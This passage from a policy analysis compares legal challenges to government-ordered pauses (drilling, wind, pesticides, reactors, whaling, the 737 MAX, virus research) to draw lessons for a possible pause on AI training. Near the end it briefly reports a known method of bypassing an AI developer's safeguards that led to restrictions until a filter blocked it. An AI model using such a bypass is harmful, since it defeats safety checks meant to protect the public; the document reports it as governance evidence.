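Estimates of the economic damage mattered in court because the companies had to show irreparable harm, but the estimates varied widely. According to Feinberg, government officials projected that the Gulf region would lose more than 23,000 jobs and more than $10 billion in industry spending because of the pause. An interagency government report in September 2010 gave a much lower estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs lost temporarily.

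*The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (Drew, 2010) cites a late-August newspaper report that found even less damage. Unemployment claims linked to the oil industry along the Gulf coast were in the hundreds, and only two of the 33 deepwater rigs had left the Gulf.

These figures measure different things. The projections estimate the total loss of work, including at suppliers and local businesses that depend on oil workers' spending. Unemployment claims leave out people whose employers postponed hiring them or cut their hours. The August figures also covered only the first three months, when many companies were keeping their crews and rigs in place until they knew how long the pause would last. Drew suggests that the early court victory may have persuaded oil companies to stay in the Gulf. If so, the low figures would partly reflect the expectation that the pause would end soon,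 and would be a poor guide to the job losses from a halt that companies expected to last.

In court, the government argued that the pause affected 33 wells, or less than one percent of the roughly 3,600 oil and gas structures in the Gulf. But the pause was aimed at new deepwater wells, and most of those structures were producing from existing wells. A company that served deepwater drilling could lose much of its business while production elsewhere continued.

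### Gas exports and wind power

Three later pauses met similar objections under two presidents. On 26 January 2024 the Biden administration stopped deciding new applications to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a US free-trade agreement, while the Energy Department updated its studies of the effects of exports. Sixteen states sued. On 1 July Judge James Cain, of the federal district court for western Louisiana, stayed the pause. The Natural Gas Act requires the department to approve exports unless it finds them contrary to the public interest. About six months before the pause, the department had rejected a request from environmental groups to hold back approvals during a review, and Cain thought it had not adequately explained its change of position. His ruling did not require the department to approve any particular project. The pause formally ended in January 2025, when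 the Trump administration restarted reviews.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to issue no new approvals for wind power until they had completed a review. A group of states sued, and Patti Saris, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, vacated the halt on 8 December 2025. The agencies had given no reason for it apart from the president's instruction, much as the Interior Department had done with its 2021 pause on oil and gas leases. Saris also held that an open-ended halt violated the agencies' duty to decide applications within a reasonable time.

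Two weeks later, on 22 December, the Interior Department suspended work for 90 days on five wind projects under construction off the Atlantic coast. The department cited classified reports about risks to national security, a subject on which judges usually give the government wide latitude. Yet by 2 February 2026, judges in three federal district courts had allowed work to resume on every project. One of them, Judge Brian Murphy in Massachusetts, pointed out that the government was letting the finished turbines at Vineyard Wind keep operating while it barred the company from completing the rest. This made little sense if the danger came from operating turbines.

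The five wind developers got relief in three to six weeks, about as quickly as Hornbeck had. The gas pause lasted more than five months before a judge stayed it, and the wind permit halt lasted more than ten months before a judge vacated it. The cases also differed in other ways, including when the plaintiffs sued and what relief they asked for. But a company with idle ships and crews at a half-built project can show immediate losses more easily than one waiting for approval to begin.

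### What an explanation has to contain

An agency needs some evidence that the danger extends to every company it pauses, and it needs to cite that evidence when it acts. A court does not necessarily expect a separate investigation of each company. In the drilling case, the department could have tried to show that all deepwater rigs depended on the same unreliable equipment, or that the government could not respond to a second spill while still fighting the first. Its lawyers did make the second argument, but the department had not explained it in the original order.

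An agency also has to explain why a narrower measure would not be enough. For drilling, the obvious narrower options were inspecting each rig and halting only exploratory wells. An agency may reject such options, but a court will want to see that it considered them. The second drilling order was longer and better supported, but there was no ruling on it, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied Judge Feldman on this point.

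Judges also give weight to reliance, meaning the money people have spent and the plans they have made in the expectation that the government would let them continue. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation, partly because officials had not considered how far those immigrants had relied on it. A pause that stops work already under way will usually disrupt more of these plans and investments than one that stops new applications.

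The length of a pause needs a reason too. If inspectors need ten weeks to check every rig, that supports a pause of about ten weeks. The department's May report did not connect the six-month pause with the time any safety measure would take.

These requirements come mainly from trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Several were ruling on emergency motions before they had seen a complete record. The plaintiffs also chose where to sue. The challenges to limits on oil and gas went to courts in Louisiana, while the states defending wind power sued in Massachusetts, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even so, judges in different regions found similar faults in orders from both parties' administrations.

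### Whether judges should defer when the harm may be catastrophic

The day after the drilling injunction, the government made its case for deference in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2010). It argued that an unnecessary pause would cause companies short-term economic losses, but that the harm could be far greater if the judge wrongly lifted the pause, because a second blowout could kill more people and overwhelm the crews still trying to contain the first spill.

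The department also argued that it did not owe the court formal findings, as long as a judge could find the basis for the decision somewhere in the record. It said that Congress had given the choice to the department, not to the experts who had disowned the pause. Even Louisiana, which supported the companies, accepted that drilling needed more safety measures and mainly disputed how long they would take. The state's economic team had asked the government to shorten the pause to no more than 30 days.

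Drew largely agrees that the judge deferred too little. She writes that he gave little weight to the authority Congress had delegated to Salazar, and that in assessing harm to the public he considered mainly jobs and energy supplies and paid little attention to the environment. She also criticises him for not citing *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that established the deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*. That criticism has lost force, but Feldman's ruling depended on how well the department had explained a policy choice, and *State Farm*'s limits on judges still apply to that question.

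Judge James Dennis of the Fifth Circuit came closest to siding with the government. He would have granted the stay in July 2010. In his September dissent from the court's dismissal of the appeal, he wrote that the blowout had raised grave concerns about unrecognised and "perhaps currently irremediable dangers" in deepwater drilling. Yet he never concluded that the pause was lawful. He objected that his colleagues refused to decide. In an earlier dissent, from the court's order of 16 August, he argued that the department would learn from a ruling what evidence it needed for similar action in future, and that companies could then plan for the risk of another pause. He also thought it unlikely, if not impossible, that the courts could finish reviewing a six-month pause before it expired, even on an accelerated timetable.

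The government's argument is strongest in the first weeks after a disaster, when officials have to act before investigators know what happened, and weaker as a justification for a full six months. A severe danger can make it reasonable to halt an activity on incomplete evidence, but an agency can still write down what it knows, which alternatives it has rejected and how long it needs to learn more. Salazar's department produced 22 pages of reasons within three weeks of losing in court. It might have avoided much of the litigation by ordering a 30-day halt in May, which Louisiana's team was prepared to accept, and using that time to write the longer explanation.

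## Precaution and proportionality in European courts

Judge Feldman blocked the first drilling pause mainly because the Interior Department had halted 33 wells on evidence about one rig. EU judges are more willing to let officials act before knowing how far a danger extends. But EU judges also expect officials to weigh the costs of a halt, and German judges expect officials to hear from the companies first. Officials in Brussels and in the German state of Hesse lost cases because they skipped one of these steps.

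### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle allows EU institutions to restrict an activity while scientists are still unsure whether it is dangerous, or how dangerous it is. *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), an EU General Court ruling on insecticides, describes three stages for applying the principle. Officials identify a possible harm, scientific experts assess the risk using the best available data, and the officials then decide whether society should accept that risk. The last decision is political, and judges give officials wide discretion in making it. Health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests, even if some businesses lose a great deal of money.

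Officials may not invoke the precautionary principle on "mere conjecture". The data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they can't prove it. Officials can also use the principle only when exercising powers that other laws give them. Precaution therefore makes a pause easier to justify, but it would not help an authority that, like the CDC in the eviction case, had no power to order one.

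Under the proportionality test, courts assess the measure rather than the danger. The measure must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary. Officials must choose the least burdensome measure that would work, and the harm it causes must not be out of proportion to the aim. On paper, this is stricter than the US requirement to consider narrower measures. But in fields such as agriculture, where EU legislators have broad political responsibility, judges strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim.

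### Two pesticide restrictions

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that can spread through a plant into its pollen and nectar. In 2012 scientists published three studies suggesting that doses too low to kill bees could still harm them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess three of the chemicals. In January 2013 EFSA reported high risks to bees from several uses, along with many gaps in the data. That May, the Commission banned most uses of the three chemicals on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. In August it restricted fipronil, an insecticide from another chemical family.

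Neither restriction had an end date, although the Commission had promised to start reviewing new evidence on neonicotinoids within two years. They therefore resemble a six-month pause less closely than the drilling orders do, but they show how much evidence and analysis EU judges expect.

The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged the neonicotinoid restriction. They argued that the data showed a risk only to individual bees, and that the survival of colonies was what mattered. Both sides accepted that losing enough bees would endanger a colony but disagreed about how many. The Commission regarded losses above 3.5 percent as more than negligible, Bayer pointed to a draft limit of 7 percent, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the threshold above 20 percent. The General Court held that the Commission did not have to wait for scientists to settle the question.

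The judges also let the Commission restrict uses that EFSA had not assessed. For one of the chemicals, EFSA had found a high risk from the droplets that maize plants exude, and maize was the only crop with data. The Commission assumed that other crops which exude droplets could also be dangerous, and the court accepted this. The Commission had also restricted spraying on leaves, which EFSA had not yet assessed. The judges said that preventive measures may cover unassessed uses if officials can reasonably assume that the risks are similar. They noted that the Commission's only evidence on how sprayed chemicals reach pollen was a single study of a different neonicotinoid, but they dismissed the manufacturers' case in full.

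By contrast, the General Court of the European Union annulled most of the fipronil restriction. BASF, the manufacturer, won by relying on the precautionary principle, which usually helps regulators. The court's press release on both rulings, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), explains that the Commission breached this principle by not comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing.

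Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint about the neonicotinoid restriction, but the Commission could produce an internal note dated 21 January 2013, five days after EFSA published its findings. An annex summarised a study, commissioned by the manufacturers, of a ban's effects on the economy and employment. The Commission also admitted there that it had no complete overview of alternative products. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended some uses for several years without reporting any harm to farming. Syngenta objected that the Commission had never investigated whether there was any harm, but the court allowed the Commission to rely on the absence of such reports.

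The difference between the two cases was therefore quite small. For neonicotinoids, the Commission had some evidence that officials had considered the likely costs, and it did not need a formal report or precise estimates. It had no such evidence for fipronil.

Officials would be unwise to rely on an internal note today, because the Commission's 2017 guidance appears to require a formal impact assessment for every precautionary decision, as Bozzini and Stokes (2018) point out in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*. They also doubt that science and politics are as separate as the judges assumed. The Commission gave EFSA between five and eight months, depending on the start date used, so EFSA finished before new guidance on testing was ready. The judges treated this timing as a matter for the Commission. But a deadline determines which evidence the scientists can consider, so a political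 choice had affected the assessment that the judges accepted as scientifically sound.

Exemptions also helped the Commission. National governments could authorise a restricted pesticide for up to 120 days if farmers had no alternative, and several did. The court took this as a sign that the restriction would harm farming less than Syngenta claimed. Exemptions can help a pause survive in court, but they also reduce how much of the activity stops.

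### Who could sue, and how long it took

Bayer could challenge the restrictions on its chemicals but not the ban on seeds treated with them, because it did not sell treated seeds. The ban would reduce its sales, but the General Court regarded that as an economic effect of its customers' decisions, not a change in Bayer's own legal position. BASF's challenge to the fipronil seed ban failed for the same reason. In Louisiana, by contrast, the court let Hornbeck bring its challenge even though it was also a supplier. If the EU paused AI training, chip makers and data-centre owners probably could not challenge the pause directly and would have to leave that to the developers.

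The manufacturers of neonicotinoids sued in August 2013 and lost in May 2018. Bayer appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, and lost again on 6 May 2021 in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). PAN Europe, a campaign group that had intervened in the case, reported the ruling that day. The restriction stayed in force throughout, because a lawsuit against an EU institution does not suspend the measure it challenges unless a judge orders a suspension. By May 2021, the EU had extended the ban to all outdoor use.

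Even the unlawful restriction on fipronil lasted nearly five years before the court annulled it. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reports that the annulment made little difference to farmers because BASF had decided not to renew the product's registration as a seed treatment. If a challenge to a six-month EU pause took as long, the pause would expire years before the General Court ruled on it. A developer's only realistic remedy in Luxembourg would be an interim order suspending the pause, much as US companies depend on preliminary injunctions.

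### Germany's three-month reactor shutdown

The German government acted much faster after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that reactors that had started operating in or before 1980 would close for three months. Because German states supervise nuclear plants, the federal environment ministry asked the states concerned to order the closures. On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to close both reactors at Biblis. RWE shut down Biblis A, and Biblis B was already offline for scheduled work.

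The order relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervising authority temporarily stop a plant if radiation could endanger life, health or property. The government argued that a suspected danger was enough. According to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*, RWE answered that Biblis met every safety requirement, so there were no legal grounds for closing it.

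In February 2013 Hesse's Higher Administrative Court ruled the order unlawful because the ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing it and had exceeded its discretion, Power Magazine reports. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the state's appeal that December because Hesse had not convincingly explained why it had skipped the hearing. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* quotes the judges as calling this "a substantial procedural error". Gärditz's commentary on the appeal decision, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, calls the federal government's announcement hasty.

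German law lets an authority act without a hearing if the decision cannot wait. Hesse would have struggled to show that its decision could not wait, since the accident had happened in Japan and RWE could have commented within a few days. The required hearing may be minimal. In the EU pesticide review, the Commission had to give manufacturers a period for comments, but the General Court held that they had no right to delay the decision while they produced detailed new studies.

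The ruling came too late to affect the reactors. They had stayed shut after the three months ended in June 2011, and on 6 August an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act took away the right to operate Biblis A and B, as the state's environment minister later recounted in the Hessischer Landtag's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*. The pause did not hold up in court, but the reactors never restarted because the legislature had replaced the temporary order with a permanent law, which did not depend on whether Hesse had heard RWE.

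A US court would probably have dismissed RWE's case as moot. In Germany, a plaintiff with a sufficient interest can still ask for a declaration that an order was unlawful after the order has ceased to have effect. The *Editorial* (2013) in the energy-law journal ZNER notes that the Hessian court accepted RWE's interest in such a declaration. The declaration can support a claim for damages.

### Why E.ON got no damages

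It was unclear who would pay for the losses from the unlawful order. Members of Hesse's state parliament asked whether the federal government agreed with Hesse's premier that it would have to cover any damages (Hessischer Landtag, 2013). RWE estimated its losses at more than €1 billion in 2011 alone, but that figure covered the whole phase-out, so it overstates the cost of the three-month order.

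Another operator, E.ON, doubted that the shutdown was legal but did not challenge it at the time. It later sued the federal government and the states of Lower Saxony and Bavaria for about €380 million over the three-month closure of its Unterweser and Isar 1 reactors. A regional court in Hanover dismissed the claim in July 2016. Under German law, people cannot recover losses from an unlawful official act if they deliberately or negligently failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the losses. E.ON could have challenged the shutdown orders in 2011, and the challenge would normally have suspended them at once.

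This automatic suspension puts a German company in a stronger position than an American one, which needs an injunction. An authority can prevent the suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, but it must justify the urgency. Even so, Biblis A stayed shut after RWE sued. Like the deepwater drillers in 2010, RWE had little reason to restart while the government was preparing another halt. RWE's damages claim never reached a final judgment.

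An AI developer that complied with a legally doubtful order in Germany, and sued only after it expired, could lose its claim to compensation for the same reason E.ON did.

The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the statutory phase-out in 2016, but required the federal government to compensate nuclear operators for some lost generating rights and wasted investments. In 2020 it ruled that the government's first attempt to do so was inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four operators a total of about €2.4 billion. The settlement covered the phase-out and did not compensate anyone for the three-month shutdown.

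### An undeclared pause on modified crops

Between June 1999 and August 2003, the EU gave no final approval to any genetically modified crop or food under its main approval procedures, although it had never formally decided to stop. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about this de facto pause to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 2006 a panel ruled that it had caused "undue delay", in breach of a trade agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health.

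The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It accepted that an authority might need more time for a particular application, but not that evolving science justified delaying every decision. Since approvals had resumed by the time it ruled, the panel made no recommendation about the general pause. Like Ensco's lawsuit over drilling permits, the complaint led to a ruling that officials had to decide, but not that they had to approve anything. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a company affected by a similar pause would first have to persuade its government to bring one.

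### Italy's limit on ChatGPT

Italy's halt to ChatGPT in 2023 was shorter and had clearer conditions for ending it. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

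In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it and ask new users to confirm their age. It restored access on 28 April, although work on a stronger age check was to continue. This was close to a planned ending, because the authority had set out its conditions and OpenAI could meet most of them quickly. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI contested the fine in a Rome court, far too late to affect the four-week halt.

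The case shows that a European regulator can make an AI company withdraw a product within days. But it is weak evidence about a training pause. The authority was enforcing privacy law, and OpenAI could keep training models elsewhere while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. Conditions about dangerous capabilities would also be harder to write and verify than requirements for a privacy notice or an age check.

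### Whether the AI Act reaches training

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Article 93 it can then ask the provider to take measures to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

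These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Read literally, it prevents the Commission from using the Act to stop the pretraining of a new model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

There are arguments for a wider reading. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from development as well as from sale or use. The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, and the provider may learn this before training ends. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes later development by the same provider.

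The argument is strongest for a model already on the European market. If the provider kept training it with reinforcement learning, the Commission could argue that this training no longer counted as development before market placement, and that halting it was a way to reduce risk. The argument is much weaker for an entirely new model. A duty to report a training run does not imply a power to stop it, and Article 93 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall but not a halt to training. A company might also avoid the Act by using a model only internally, because the Act's recitals exclude some purely internal uses from market placement. No EU court has ruled on these questions.

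Article 14, the Act's best-known stopping rule, requires that high-risk AI systems be built and overseen so that people can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. It does not create a power to halt training. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully set out when operation may resume.

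A general EU pause on training would therefore probably need new legislation. European judges would probably review such a law leniently if officials could point to real incidents and had compared the drawbacks of acting with those of waiting. But the law would directly bind only training within the EU. To influence training in the United States, the EU would have to make access to its market depend on how companies develop their models.

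## End dates, end conditions and what happens by default

Italy's 2023 halt to ChatGPT lasted only four weeks, partly because the data protection authority had published a list of what OpenAI needed to do. Few pauses come with such a list. Some end on a set date, some end when a condition is met, and others lapse unless a legislature or agency renews them. The choice matters most when officials are late or cannot agree, because it determines whether the activity stays halted in the meantime.

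### Who has to act

When a pause has an end date, people who want a longer halt must obtain an extension before that date, as the CDC did several times for its eviction moratorium. If they are slow, the activity resumes. An end condition shifts the burden to the companies or researchers who want to resume, because the halt continues until the condition is met. A renewable pause is hardest on its supporters, because it ends the first time they fail to win a renewal.

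| How the pause ends | Who has to act | What delay does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a date | Those who want a longer halt | Ends the pause | Germany's three-month reactor shutdown |
| On a condition | Those who want to resume, or the officials responsible for the condition | Prolongs the pause | The 737 MAX grounding |
| Unless renewed | Supporters of the pause, at every renewal | Ends the pause | Congress's annual bans on offshore drilling |

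None of this stops the authority behind a pause from lifting it early. It only settles what happens if nobody intervenes.

### A whaling pause that continues by default

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, in which governments set catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted to cut the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 seasons. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The Commission was to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits. The zero limits applied to the first seasons "and thereafter", so they would continue whatever the assessment found, although the plan for an assessment led many people to expect the halt to last only a few years.

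The treaty text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946) requires three quarters of the members voting to approve any change to a catch limit. This rule made the halt harder to pass in 1982, when two supporters voting the other way would have defeated it, but has protected it since, because just over a quarter of the votes can block any change. Unless members vote to change the zero limits, they stay in place. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) shows that members had not modified the limits at that year's meeting, so the Commission only put new dates in its tables.

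The Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, and members accepted it in principle in 1994. But the members never agreed on the inspection rules they wanted in place before using it. The 1982 decision set a deadline for the review but no consequence for missing it.

The voting rule is only part of the explanation, because many countries that joined later oppose whaling. In 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to resume commercial catches, so the proposal would have failed under simple majority voting too.

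A halt so hard to lift also gives countries a reason to stay outside it. Under the treaty, a government that objects to a new limit is not bound by it. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988, but Norway and Russia never did. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

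### Drilling bans that Congress did not renew

The US Congress used the opposite default for offshore drilling. For 26 years, it put a clause in the Interior Department's annual funding law that prohibited spending on oil and gas development in certain waters (Hagerty 2010, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*). The clause expired with each funding law unless Congress enacted it again. Renewal was probably easier than it sounds, because Congress had to fund the department anyway and could copy the previous year's text.

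The politics changed in 2008, after crude oil prices had nearly doubled in a year and reached record levels (Humphries, 2008, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*). A separate presidential ban covered much of the same area and was due to last until 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*, President George W. Bush announced on 18 June that he would not lift his ban until Congress had lifted its own. He lifted it on 14 July, before Congress had done so and with four years left to run.

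Congress then left the annual offshore drilling ban out of a stopgap law that funded the government until March 2009, and the ban expired on 30 September. JURIST's *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling* (2008) reported that the Senate had approved the law by 78 votes to 12. That vote is a poor measure of support for drilling, because voting to keep the ban would have meant voting against a large package of government funding. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2008) observed that the expiry went largely unnoticed, perhaps because of the proposed Wall Street bailout. NRDC's *End of an Era* blamed high gas prices and a costly lobbying campaign by oil companies, and noted that the ban had survived every earlier attempt to repeal it.

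Nearly all of the eastern Gulf of Mexico stayed closed. A 2006 statute had put those waters off limits until 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*. The same Congress faced the same fuel prices in both cases, but it would have had to repeal the statute to open the eastern Gulf. This is unusually direct evidence that the default matters, although the areas differed in other ways. The 2006 statute was a recent compromise that had opened other parts of the Gulf, and Florida's politicians strongly defended the closure.

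The annual ban had little legal protection, but its lapse had little practical effect in the first two years. Before drilling could begin, the department still had to include the newly available waters in a five-year leasing programme and prepare sales. In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government cancelled a planned sale off Virginia.

### Repairs to the 737 MAX

The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was to last as long as the emergency required, which is a vague end condition. Over the next 20 months, the agency replaced this condition with a list of specific corrections. It published a proposed list for public comment in August 2020. The final directive, that November, required new flight-control software, wiring changes, a test of the sensors that had given false readings in both crashes, and a test flight for each aircraft before it returned to service. The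 FAA also required new pilot training.

An engineer can check whether an airline has made each of these corrections. Boeing could also shorten the halt by doing its part faster, although the FAA decided when it had done enough. Boeing had hoped to return the aircraft to service in 2019, and that December the FAA's head complained to its chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic. The FAA had set no end date, so the aircraft stayed grounded when the repairs ran late. With a fixed date, the agency would have had to justify an extension each time.

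The FAA's decision did not bind other countries. European regulators cleared the aircraft two months later, after their own review, and China cleared it about a year after the FAA.

### A rule on nuclear waste

US reactor licensing could resume only after the regulator had done work of its own. For years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had relied on a general finding that plants could safely store used fuel until the country had a permanent place to put it, so it didn't have to re-examine the question for each licence. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck the finding down because the agency had not considered what would happen if the government never built a permanent repository, and had not properly assessed leaks and fires in the pools that hold used fuel.

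That August the Commission said it would not issue final licences that depended on the finding until it had dealt with the ruling. Staff kept reviewing applications, so the pause covered only the last step. Existing reactors could keep running past the end of their licences if their owners had applied for renewal in time. The Commission gave its staff two years to write a new rule. It approved one in August 2014, close to schedule, and then allowed licensing decisions to resume.

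The United States still had no permanent repository. The agency had met the condition by analysing what would happen without one, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in 2016. Applicants could do little to speed up the rule, but they had a target date and knew which document they were waiting for. The agency also had reason to write the rule carefully, because a second defeat in court might have halted licensing again.

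### The first pause on virus research

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that improve a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. The government also encouraged scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

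The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new federal policy. An advisory board would first draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference on them. Officials expected these steps to take six months and the policy another three.

The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. The White House issued guidance on 9 January 2017, but the health department did not publish its review framework until 19 December. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended the pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the framework, a panel from several disciplines would review the riskiest proposals before NIH decided whether to fund them. The government lifted the pause without concluding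 that the experiments were safe. Experts interviewed for CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* generally welcomed the framework, but some said it left important questions open, such as how scientists should publish risky results.

The pause covered 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times, in an interview cited in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, that ten of the projects later received exemptions. Nearly half could therefore restart before the pause ended. Exemptions may have made a three-year delay easier to tolerate, since the scientists with the most urgent work had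 less reason to campaign against it.

### The second pause, from 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump began a new pause with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It directed federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research "at least until" the White House science office had completed a new oversight policy, which was due within 120 days, by 2 September.

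The words "at least" made this condition weaker than the one in 2014, when the government promised to declare the pause over once it adopted a policy. In 2025 it promised only not to end the suspension before adopting one.

The order's scope was also wider and less certain, covering research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus, if the work could have significant consequences for society. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed some that they thought did not. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis,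 and another 172 awards that NIH had flagged for possible suspension. In July 2025 the microbiology society ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

The science office missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it, even though he favours tighter limits on the research. The suspended laboratories could not have used the order to enforce the deadline, because under a standard clause it creates no legal rights against the government.

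The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and did not end the suspension. By then officials had changed the end condition twice. In the order, the condition was completion of the policy. NIH changed this to "implementation" in a June 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine. Under the 2026 policy, the suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up an independent review body.

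The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to create the review body. The policy sets two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, uses the 120-day deadline and states that the suspension will end as soon as the guidance and the review body are in place. All flagged projects remain paused until then. It is unclear whether the government has met these deadlines.

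Some of the research will not resume even when the pause ends, because the policy permanently prohibits federal funding for work that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that only might meet the definition can then go to the review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable.

### Whether conditions outlast dates

These cases give some evidence that pauses with an end condition last longer than pauses with an end date. The 737 MAX grounding, the licensing suspension and both gain-of-function pauses all lasted more than a year, and the gain-of-function pauses ran far past the government's timetable. The second deepwater drilling pause had an end date but was lifted seven weeks early.

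But officials may choose conditions for problems they already expect to take a long time, in which case the condition doesn't explain why the pause lasts. Dates can also work well for long halts. Congress renewed its offshore bans for 26 years, and the eastern Gulf closure lasted until its end date in 2022, by which time President Trump had closed those waters for another ten years. The cases do show fairly clearly that when a halt can't end until a condition is met, delay prolongs the halt, whether or not the danger is still there.

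A condition can therefore keep an activity paused when the people doing it have no way to meet the condition themselves. Tuberculosis researchers had to wait for the science office to write its policy, however safe their own laboratories were. The risk is greatest when the officials who must meet the condition lose nothing by being late. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, which makes AI training wait for a new department's safety rules, has a condition of this type.

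A vague condition can also make a pause too easy to end. If training may resume once it is "safe", an administration that wants to restart it can declare it safe, and one that wants to continue the halt can call for more research. Courts offer some protection against both. Judge Saris vacated the halt on wind approvals partly because it was open-ended, but her ruling came after more than ten months, and an AI developer might have no pending application on which to base a similar challenge.

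A pause can combine a condition with a date and end at whichever comes first, as the Forest Service's pause on new roads did. This protects companies from an agency that never finishes its work, but it also gives them a reason to slow that work down, because the pause will end anyway. Legislators who fear a dangerous restart more than a long delay could instead require a vote or a published finding on the final date and have the pause continue without one. That would be closer to the whaling model, including its tendency to drive out those who object.

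### What makes a condition checkable

It should be clear in advance who decides whether the condition has been met. For the 737 MAX, it was the FAA Administrator. The 2014 research pause was to end when "the U.S. Government" declared it over, which did not identify a specific official. If the paused company decides for itself, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October 2026, outsiders have to rely on its judgment.

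The decision-maker also needs a test that can be failed. "Boeing has installed the new software" is such a test, and "the emergency has passed" is barely one. The test for lifting the US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fell in between. Access returned in stages once a filter blocked one known method of bypassing the safeguards. Perez treats this as a useful example of reopening on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI systems largely neglect. Anthropic had argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had comparable capabilities. But the government never published a specific finding about national security, so outsiders could not tell whether the filter had removed the danger that worried it or only the most visible example.

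Publishing the evidence lets other people find mistakes before the activity resumes. Pilots, airlines and relatives of people who died in the crashes commented on the FAA's proposed repairs for the 737 MAX. An AI developer would object that some test results reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. An agency could keep those details confidential and still publish the test, the pass mark and the result.

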